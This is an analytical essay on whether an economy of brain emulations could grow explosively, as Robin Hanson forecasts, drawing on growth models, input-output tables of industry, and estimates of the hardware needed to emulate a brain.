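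Later authors summarise the paper differently. Erdil and Besiroglu say that growth after the change roughly matches the rate at which computing improves, which they give as 40 percent a year. Halving prices every two years raises computing per dollar by 41 percent a year, but the paper's figure for output is 45 percent, as Trammell and Korinek report in the longer version of their review. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the doubling time as "on the order of months", which fits the version with larger exponents better than the main one.

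### Gradual change and learning by doing

In the simplest version, the transition is abrupt because every human job becomes suitable for machines at the same moment. Hanson also tried a version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do all the jobs below a moving border. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. Growth before and after the transition is much the same as in the simplest version, even when Hanson separates software and education from other capital.

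In both versions technology improves at a fixed pace. Hanson also let it improve with experience, so that general technology depends on everything produced so far and computer prices depend on all the computers made so far. He chose the strength of these effects to match growth before the change. The economy's doubling time then falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over only about 4 percent of human work. If they take over slightly more, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating. A result this sensitive to one number is a weak basis for a forecast, and Hanson relied on the fixed pace for his main conclusions.

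As further support, he cited his own projection from economic history. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. No such change had occurred by the end of that year.

### Constant or diminishing returns?

Hanson's model grows quickly only if computer prices fall. The AK model doesn't need falling prices because its exponents add up to 1, while Hanson's add up to only 0.77. Doubling every machine and every worker in his model raises output by 71 percent, so continued investment adds less and less output. He chose these exponents to keep the estimate conservative and to rule out ever-accelerating growth.

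*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises recent growth forecasts for relying on the AK model, whose simplest form just sets the exponent on capital to 1. That assumption is better justified if workers can be copied. If one factory with its machines and staff makes a thousand cars a day, an identical second factory should make another thousand. The argument fails for inputs that can't be copied, such as land.

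Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent, the exponents on everything else would add up to 0.95. Output per unit of capital would then fall by about 11 percent each time capital grew tenfold, and by half once capital had grown a million-fold. The economy that doubled every 2.1 months would still be doubling every 4.2 months after twenty doublings. With Hanson's exponents, which add up to 0.77, the same million-fold growth would cut output per unit of capital to one twenty-fourth of its starting value. Hanson's total therefore looks too low, although the share going to land or energy could rise if either became hard to replace.

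### Larger cities

Hanson expects emulations to benefit from a second effect of scale. People in larger cities produce more, partly because they can find more specialised colleagues, customers and suppliers nearby. By his figures, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10 percent. A city twice as large also has 21 percent more patents per person and needs 11 percent less road and 9 percent less electrical cable per person. But it has 12 percent more crime per person, and traffic congestion costs each resident 34 percent more.

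Disease, crime and the difficulty of transport have limited the size of cities. In the farming era, when these problems were severe, most people lived in communities of around a thousand. Industrial countries reduced these problems, and their people are now spread roughly evenly between small towns, medium-sized cities and very large ones.

Emulations could meet in virtual offices without travelling, and move to another part of the city over a data line. This would largely eliminate congestion, so Hanson thinks most of them might live in a few enormous cities, or even one. In *The Future Of Cities*, he says they would need little space and have little to do with the countryside. He also suspects that national borders limit the size of some cities, since Seoul already holds 53 percent of South Korea's urban population and Tokyo 44 percent of Japan's.

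Fast emulations would have good reason to stay close together, even if they met virtually. A signal takes at least a tenth of a millisecond to cross 30 kilometres, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as a tenth of a second.

If the 10 percent gain per doubling held from a city of 10 million to one of 10 billion, about ten doublings, output per worker would rise 2.6-fold. In the AK model, growth would speed up by the same factor. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the gap between cities reflects able people moving to large ones. Goods, power and cooling would also have to reach the computers. One reader of Hanson's post objected that emulations would want bodies for the same reasons people do, which would bring back some of the traffic.

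### Automating production and automating research

Emulated workers could staff factories, laboratories or both. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is a more reliable route to fast growth than automating research. Machines and machine workers can then make more of themselves, as in the AK model, and the economy grows quickly even if nobody invents anything. If technology also improves at a steady pace, B rises and growth accelerates.

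Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If emulations do all the research but people still have to make the goods, better technology raises output, which pays for more computers and therefore more emulated researchers. But ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of a percent. Each round of this feedback is then only a third as large as the one before, and all the rounds together add up to one and a half times the first. In the long run, automation raises the growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, so growth would still fade if the population stayed constant.

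A large temporary burst could come before that. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if the software were as efficient as the brain.

A third may also be too low for emulations. Less able people have joined the research workforce as it has grown, and one estimate that corrects for this puts the figure at three fifths. Employers of emulations could avoid the problem by copying their best researchers. If the figure were above one, each round would be larger than the last and growth would accelerate without limit. Some estimates for computer chips and software are above one, though they leave out help from other industries.

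Other factors could slow growth. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Some knowledge comes only from making and selling things, so a larger laboratory can't produce it. Companies may also invest less in research if they expect a rival's invention to displace theirs within weeks.

When both production and research are automated, the two loops reinforce each other. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if the exponents on all the inputs that investment can increase, plus the return to research, add up to more than one. Hanson's 0.77 for the exponents and Bloom's 0.32 for the return to research add up to 1.09. If research in Hanson's model responded to investment, growth would therefore keep accelerating instead of settling at 45 percent. Output in the equations would become infinite on a finite date, so some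 scarce resource would have to slow the real economy before then.

Growth may become explosive even if only part of production is automated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and its growth becomes explosive within six years. They based the simulation on trends in AI, but emulation software may not improve at the same pace.

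Hanson expects early emulations to lack good bodies, so they would take over research and office work before most factory work. The economy could therefore have millions of emulated researchers for some time before it could double every few months.

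## How short could the economy's doubling time become?

Hanson forecasts that an economy of emulations would double every month or faster. World output now doubles about every 15 years, so growth would have to become about 180 times as fast. A year of monthly doubling would make the economy 4,096 times larger. Growth theory allows this but doesn't predict it. In the AK model, monthly doubling requires capital to produce at least 8.3 times its own value each year, even if all output is reinvested. American capital produced 0.29 times its value in 2019. Hanson's argument for monthly doubling therefore relies on the history of growth and on how fast factories produce equipment.

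### Extrapolating from past eras

Hanson divides history into eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps. In IEEE Spectrum, he estimates that the population of our ancestors grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during 2 million years of foraging. That takes eight or nine doublings, or one every quarter of a million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled roughly every 900 years. With the industrial revolution, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson rounds the farming figure to a thousand years and adds two earlier eras.

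| What grew | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 500 million years | |
| Animal brains | 30 million years | 17-fold |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 120-fold |
| Farmers | 900 to 1,000 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

The genome era is the most speculative of these. Hanson dates its start to about ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth.

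For his forecast, he assumes the next jump will be about as large as the last two. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives a doubling time of three months, and dividing by 250 gives about three weeks. The range printed in the magazine is "from a week to a month", but a week would require a jump of nearly 800-fold. A month is within the corrected range, though it requires a jump closer to the one at the start of farming than to the one at the industrial revolution.

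Hanson also extrapolates from past jumps in the growth rate to estimate how long the next would take. Each took less time than the old economy took to double, so the next should take less than 15 years. He calculates that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He expects the new era to last only a year or so before something else changes.

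Two jumps provide little basis for predicting a third. If jump sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting the next one from the observed 60 and 250 gives an 80 percent interval from about 3-fold to 5,500-fold, or a doubling time between one day and five and a half years. Including the two prehuman jumps would narrow this to between nine days and 20 months, but would mean treating guesses about ancient genomes and brains as data. Both intervals assume that another jump will come.

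Hanson's forecasts from this history have varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output and concluded that they "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days. *The Age of Em* gives a doubling time of less than a month. Hanson also complained that IEEE Spectrum had made the opening of his article too bold. He had written that such a change "may" follow, but the published version reads "I expect".

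### Gradual acceleration and other readings of history

Erdil and Besiroglu favour a theory in which growth accelerated gradually, without separate eras. For most of history, technology limited how many people could survive, so better technology allowed a larger population, which had more ideas. Under these conditions, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The acceleration stopped in the twentieth century as population growth slowed in richer countries, and workers made in factories could restart it.

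This theory also supports very fast growth, but it gives no specific doubling time for the next era, because growth keeps speeding up until something runs short. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that economists dispute how well the theory fits the distant past and how reliable the old data are. When the estimates are centuries apart, a sudden jump and a steep but smooth acceleration look much alike.

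Another group of economists doubts that modern growth is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, with the yearly amount increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1 percent at first but by only half a percent once it reaches 200. This fits poorly with Hanson's picture of an industrial era with a constant growth rate, but it is less of a problem for the forecast, since growth in the AK model doesn't depend on rising productivity.

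The best historical support for Hanson may be the research that *Explosive growth from substitution* describes on one jump in growth, the industrial revolution. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarce and expensive. But land rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power replaced fuel and muscle power that had depended on farmland. Emulations could similarly end the economy's dependence on human labour. The comparison makes another acceleration more plausible, though it doesn't show how large it would be.

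### One factory and a whole economy

Hanson's other evidence is that factories usually double physical capital in "a few weeks to a few months". He gives no data for this, but it is about right for some industries. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of online articles, calculates how long each American industry would take to pay back the cost of its own expansion if machines did all the work around the clock. The results are 18 days for iron and steel, 19 days for machine shops, and 29 days for machine tools. But the same data imply that the whole economy could double only about every seven months.

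The two results differ because an industry's payback time includes only its own product. For a machine shop, it includes the machine-shop work needed to build another shop. It excludes the building, the steel and the power supply, and the mines and furnaces needed to produce them, all of which would have to double too.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories, reports that American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. This estimate leaves out the cost of labour, which would lengthen it, and the possibility of running factories day and night, which would shorten it.

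### The fastest growth possible if labour were free

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces such rough comparisons with a calculation for the whole American economy. It uses input-output tables, in which the government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The calculation has four steps:

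1. For each of 398 industries, list the materials it uses per dollar of output. Cars, for example, need steel, electronics and plastics.
2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and the rate at which they wear out.
3. Set consumption and foreign trade to zero, so that everything left after materials and repairs becomes new capital.
4. Find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate without running short of anything.

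In symbols, let x be the list of industries' outputs, A the materials they use, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital needed per unit of yearly output. Steady growth at rate g requires

(I − A − D)·x = g·B·x,

where I is the identity matrix, so the left side is what remains of output after materials and repairs. With only one industry, the equation reduces to a division. If a dollar of output takes 40 cents of materials, 5 cents of repairs and 90 cents of capital, the growth rate is 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 0.61 a year, and output doubles every 14 months.

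The actual tables happen to give the same rate, 0.61, if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. With round-the-clock "emergency" operation, as in wartime, the rate is 0.85. If every plant ran all 168 hours a week, it would be 1.38. Part 1 then adds the costs that the assumption of free labour leaves out. The table below converts Part 1's growth rates, as revised in May 2026, into doubling times in months.

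| Costs included (each row adds to the one above) | Present hours | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Typical consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

An automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns. Tables for other rich countries give similar results, with doubling times under free labour ranging from about 12 months in France to 21 in Germany.

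The second row assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present hours would be 25 months instead of 15. An emulation might need more than 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

An economy that doubles every month has a growth rate of 8.3 a year. That is six times the rate with free labour and plants that never stop, and almost nine times the rate when plants never stop but costs and delays are included.

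### Which industries set the limit

In the fastest-growing economy, robots and computers would make up only about 2 percent of output, while construction, machinery and primary metals would expand from about 6 percent to 43 percent. Energy limits growth most, because the oil, gas and power industries take longest to produce as much as their own expansion uses. According to Part 4, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

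Replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels would lower the economy's maximum growth rate to 0.48 a year, a minimum doubling time of 17 months, because new solar capacity takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it.

Today's economy is also a poor starting point for fast growth, since it makes mostly consumer goods and services. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the fastest path from the present mix of industries to the fastest-growing one while keeping living standards constant. In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy output, which Part 2 treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again.

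In Hanson's extrapolation, the economy is doubling every month within five years of the first signs of change. In the Part 2 model, energy output has only slightly more than doubled by then, even though a planner directs all investment towards growth. The results differ partly because the Part 2 model holds technology fixed.

### Better production methods

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of known methods alone would let the economy double every four to eight months. Automated firms would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because the economy would outgrow a durable machine early in its working life.

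Free labour would also make old production methods useful again. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could reproduce itself faster than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. With free labour, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy.

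Part 3 concludes that known methods can't take growth much beyond this range, so monthly doubling would require new technology. Part 4 describes one possibility for energy, a solar power system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, with panels of thin plastic film and batteries made mainly from iron ore. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres, such a system could take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. With factories and delays included, it could double about every 16 days.

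This is the most detailed argument that doubling in weeks is physically possible, but it covers only one industry. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Machinery, robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and Part 4 does not settle whether they could grow as fast.

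### Robot factories that improve with practice

Forethought expects robots to start with a doubling time of about a year. One of its two estimates begins with the factory figures above and assumes that skilled AI management would raise productivity two- to fourfold. The other is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that works day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But making more robots would also require new factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to a year or two, and cheaper labour in making the robots lowers it to about a year.

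The note's estimates of the doubling time aren't quite consistent. The main text rules out a decade and favours about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years". Either would be much shorter than the six years that the world's robots most recently took to double in number.

Forethought then assumes that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. It estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of their growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, then after 5.6 years there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling about every three weeks.

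Robots have plenty of room to improve like this because companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid ones by the time of the note. Mines, power stations and buildings are already so numerous that the world can't multiply them 4,096-fold to learn how to build them cheaply. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

The note takes its upper limit on the speed of growth from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, although both have brains and can carry out complex behaviour. But a rat population growing in good conditions finds its food ready-made, whereas an economy must produce everything its machines consume. The comparison therefore shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that an industrial economy can.

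### Energy, land and materials

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before land or energy became a firm limit, even with no gain in efficiency. Sunlight reaching the Earth could supply about a thousand times present energy use by one of their figures, and about ten thousand times by another. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land.

A hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings. It would take more than 17 years at 30 percent growth a year, but less than seven months at one doubling a month. Even with the larger energy figure as the limit, monthly doubling could last only 13 months. Monthly doubling could therefore be possible but brief, which fits Hanson's guess that the new era would last about a year. Emulations might prolong this growth by doing more work with each unit of energy and land.

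Oil would run short much sooner. Part 1 calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Metals are a smaller problem. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to half a percent today, and in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper might take more than three times as much equipment. But mining is such a small part of the economy that even a twentyfold increase in the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would reduce the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75.

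### Work that has to wait

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could design a factory in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for the concrete to set. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is close to the fastest that large plants are built today. Since materials arrive throughout construction, the average piece of capital sits idle for about three months before production begins.

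Part 3 uses a simple equation for the effect of waiting:

g = a·e^(−g·L),

where g is the growth rate, a is the yearly output of capital divided by its value, and L is the delay in years. With no delay, monthly doubling requires a to be 8.3. With a three-month delay, the economy has to double three times before new capital starts work, so a must be eight times as large, or about 67. Better technology would have to shorten construction as well as make capital more productive. At a doubling time of one year, the same delay would raise the required output by only 19 percent.

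Ordinary regulation would have a similar effect. A six-month wait for a building permit is a nuisance in an economy that doubles every year, but doubling every month despite that wait would require capital to be 64 times as productive. Part 3 assumes that fully automated construction would face no regulatory delay, which is a large assumption even for the slower growth rates it considers.

### Tasks that stay human, and rules that keep them so

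Emulations should be able to do almost any human job, but customers might still insist on human teachers or performers, and laws might reserve some decisions for people. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that workers freed from other tasks could move into these. If people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before there were too few people to do it.

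Erdil and Besiroglu generalise this. If people have to do a fraction f of tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others. With f at 10 percent and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With f at 25 percent and ρ at −2, which they consider pessimistic, it rises eightfold. Binder's 20-fold is the extreme case in which extra work on the other tasks can't make up for a shortage at all.

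Monthly doubling would exhaust even these large gains quickly. An eightfold rise takes three months, a 20-fold rise just over four, and a 100-fold rise less than seven. After that, further growth would depend on automating the remaining tasks or persuading people to accept emulations for them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks that improve slowly "weak links" and argue that they restrain growth from automation. In the American industries they study, machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Much of the benefit of automation has therefore come from moving tasks from people to machines. For emulations, the weak links would include any tasks that only biological people are allowed to do.

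Governments could also try to prevent the change altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely to succeed, because the gains would be so large. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Binder adds that countries that agreed to stop would also have to stop every other country. If these arguments are right, regulation would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. It could still keep growth below its maximum speed, since building permits and safety rules can persist in countries that welcome the technology.

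### Caplan's disbelief

Caplan summarized his objections at Econlib in June 2016 and predicted that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly". He cited political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, but didn't estimate how much any of them would slow growth. He also argued that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs.

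One reader, Elias Hakansson, answered that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that doubling the supply of all three every month seems reasonable. Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck would take more than a year to double, however advanced the technology.

Caplan is right that the evidence doesn't establish monthly doubling. Hanson's historical pattern is too short, and his factory figures omit most of the economy. The case against annual doubling is much weaker. According to the input-output estimates, known methods could achieve it if machines can do all the work and their owners reinvest most of the output. Too much consumption could still prevent it, since Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

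### How likely is explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year, which doubles the economy in 2.6 years or less. They think regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation are each unlikely to prevent it. They consider a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low, but warn against confidence because the economic models have never been tested on an economy where AI does most human work.

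Their estimate provides little evidence about whether the economy could double in a month. Part of their reasoning about scarce inputs is a simple rule based on history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era, and one major bottleneck, slowing population growth, appeared over that range. From this they derive a 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth sped up tenfold again, though they lower the figure after looking at particular inputs. The same rule gives a 60 percent chance for the 180-fold increase that monthly doubling requires.

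A sceptic in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, objects that earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that electricity and computers made workers more productive but didn't let anyone manufacture workers. Binder's 2026 article makes a similar argument about physical output, and adds that neither expensive human services nor a shortage of new ideas would stop machines from building more machines. He forecasts a doubling roughly every year, before accounting for new technology. He expects AI minds to outnumber people and transform production within a few doublings, but doesn't calculate how much faster the economy would then grow.

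## How much would better and faster hardware add?

Growth in an emulation economy depends heavily on what it costs to run one worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers raise growth to 30 percent a year once the hardware for each costs about $15,000. A single AI chip already costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and one detailed emulation would need roughly 20,000 such chips. Better hardware could make each emulation both cheaper and faster.

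### More copies or faster ones

Suppose a project needs 100 researcher-years of work. Ten of those years must be worked one after another, because each result determines the next question. Any number of people can share the other 90. The owner has enough hardware to run 100 emulations at human speed, and the hardware an emulation needs is proportional to its speed.

| Copies | Speed-up | Years for sequential work | Years for shared work | Total |
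|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In general, the time needed is

T = q·W/k + (1 − q)·W/B,

where W is the total work, q the share that must happen in sequence, k the speed-up, and B the number of human-speed emulations the hardware could run. The second term doesn't contain k, so the shared work takes equally long whether many slow workers do it or a few fast ones. Speed only shortens the sequential part. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

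This formula implies that an owner should always prefer speed to more copies. Copies become more attractive when progress is limited by something other than thinking. If the project also has to wait three years for experiments, the single fast researcher finishes in 4 years and the hundred slow ones in 13.9, so the advantage of speed shrinks from elevenfold to 3.5-fold. A company that serves a thousand customers at once needs a thousand copies, because the customers talk at human speed.

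A fast emulation would also have to wait for its tools. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that computers would seem slower to it, and therefore less useful, and that messages would seem to take longer to cross the Earth. He expected high speeds to be worthwhile mainly once emulations made up more of the economy and whole communities of them could run at the same faster pace.

### What the 2008 roadmap expected

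The computing power an emulation needs depends mostly on how much biological detail it must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom made a separate estimate for each level of detail. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the computation needed to update each part, then projected when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run each model in real time.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | Year, fast price trend | Year, slow price trend |
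|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Single spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

The fast trend came from supercomputers, whose processing power per dollar was rising tenfold every 3.7 years. The slow one came from ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to make the same gain. A budget of $1 billion would bring the dates forward by about 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one.

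The slow trend has been much more accurate so far. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, performed 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024. If it cost $600 million, the price they give as typical for such machines, $1 million bought about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about twice what the slow trend implies for 2024, but less than 1/300 of what the fast trend implied for 2019.

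Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing power a more serious problem than memory. Since then, processing power has grown much faster than memory. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now regard memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

### Brain-sized simulations today

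A human-scale model needs about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and about 10¹⁹ operations a second, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The figures are for the more detailed of the report's two reference models, in which each neuron has five electrical segments and synapses weaken with use and then recover. Neither model can form lasting memories.

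Researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though these are not emulations of anyone. One model from 2024 used 14,012 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The simulation used 11.2 million processor cores but reached only about 1 percent of their peak speed. Delivering signals to scattered synapses keeps processors waiting for data, so its speed depends more on memory than on calculation.

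Memory also determined the smallest machine that could run the model. The model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

Emulations could not use one of the team's best ways of saving memory. The synapses in the simulation are random and never change, so the program can recalculate them as needed instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 percent of what it had been. A real person's synapses hold what that person has learned, so an emulation would have to store them.

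### From 209,000 chips to 20,000

Four steps give a rough estimate for an emulation that can learn, running at human speed on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

1. **Run the full model.** A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating all of them 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ a second, because its fastest circuits are designed for multiplying matrices and are little help here. The calculation would need 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory at every update would need about eight million.
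2. **Add learning.** Rules for lasting changes to synapses might double the calculation, to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They might also double the memory, to about 5 petabytes.
3. **Update synapses only when signals arrive.** Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so almost all of the 10,000 updates are wasted. Between signals, a synapse's state fades along a known curve. The program can wait for the next signal and then work out the current state in about 100 operations. For a synapse that receives one signal a second, this replaces 80,000 operations. The neurons still need constant updates, and keeping track of signals takes extra work, so the whole model might need 25 times less calculation. With less precise numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, about 9,000 chips would be enough.
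4. **Fit everything into memory.** Less precise numbers also reduce the memory to about 3.5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that still takes about 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the memory to between 1 and 2 petabytes, or 12,500 to 25,000 chips.

An emulation would need about 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a middle estimate of 20,000. The first three steps remove so much calculation that the number of chips needed depends on memory.

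This estimate could easily be wrong. Nobody has shown that a brain model still behaves normally after losing most of its weak synapses, and the allowance for learning is a guess because the update rules are unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of segments. With 100 segments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 46,000 chips. A virtual world for the emulation to live in would add little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing one, with all the senses, would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which a few H100s could provide.

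### How fast could an emulation run?

If memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, the emulation can run somewhat faster without extra chips. Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed then fails at low speeds, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. An owner should therefore run each emulation as fast as its chips allow before paying for another copy.

The model's time steps limit how fast it can run. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond in the brain, and the chips must exchange signals during the calculation. At k times human speed, a step has to finish in 100/k microseconds. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for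 the neuron calculations.

This cluster could therefore reach at most about five times human speed, and only if it handled synapses very efficiently. If the saving in the third step is only 25-fold, the same chips would reach about twice human speed.

More chips would speed up an emulation because each chip would have fewer neurons to update. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes running their whole-brain model, it ran about 3.8 times as fast. A half-size model gained almost as much from the first quadrupling of nodes, but the next doubling made it only about 1.5 times as fast because communication between nodes had begun to slow it down.

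At 100 times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a single link in LineShine. But signals also take time to travel through a brain. In the LineShine model they arrive after 76 steps on average, and the program uses this delay to send them in batches. If engineers kept closely connected neurons on the same chip, emulations might run well above five times human speed, at a higher cost.

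Hanson's 1994 essay describes an emulation that runs at about 260 times human speed in a body 7 millimetres tall. The speed follows from the body's size, since a person shrunk about 260-fold could move about 260 times as fast and would want a brain that was faster by the same factor. Its brain uses about 16 watts, and Hanson suggested that the emulation might live under water to stay cool.

Hanson assumed that a brain needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second, about a thousandth of the requirement after the third step above. He also assumed 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, about a sixteenth of 2 petabytes. The largest difference is that Hanson's emulation runs on nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built yet and which would calculate with moving parts the size of molecules. Such a computer could fit inside a tiny skull, so signals would have only millimetres to travel.

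### The price of an hour's work

GMI Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, listed the H100 at $2 an hour in 2026. At that price, an emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, and the full range is $20,000 to $80,000. Newer chips reduce the cost only a little. The B200 has 2.4 times the memory but rents for twice as much, so the same total memory would cost about $33,000 an hour. With the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, it would cost about $30,000.

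Suppose a senior engineer costs $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run at human speed would have to become 200 times cheaper to match that. If it ran at five times human speed for the same $40,000, each hour of work would cost $8,000, and it would have to become 40 times cheaper.

Zanichelli and colleagues report how quickly different parts of computers have improved over about two decades. The table shows how long each trend would take to close the gap if the price of a chip or machine stayed the same.

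| Trend | Years to become 200 times cheaper | Years to become 40 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, 3-fold every two years | 10 | 7 |
| Memory size of top supercomputers, 540-fold in 20 years | 17 | 12 |
| Speed of reading memory, 1.6-fold every two years | 23 | 16 |
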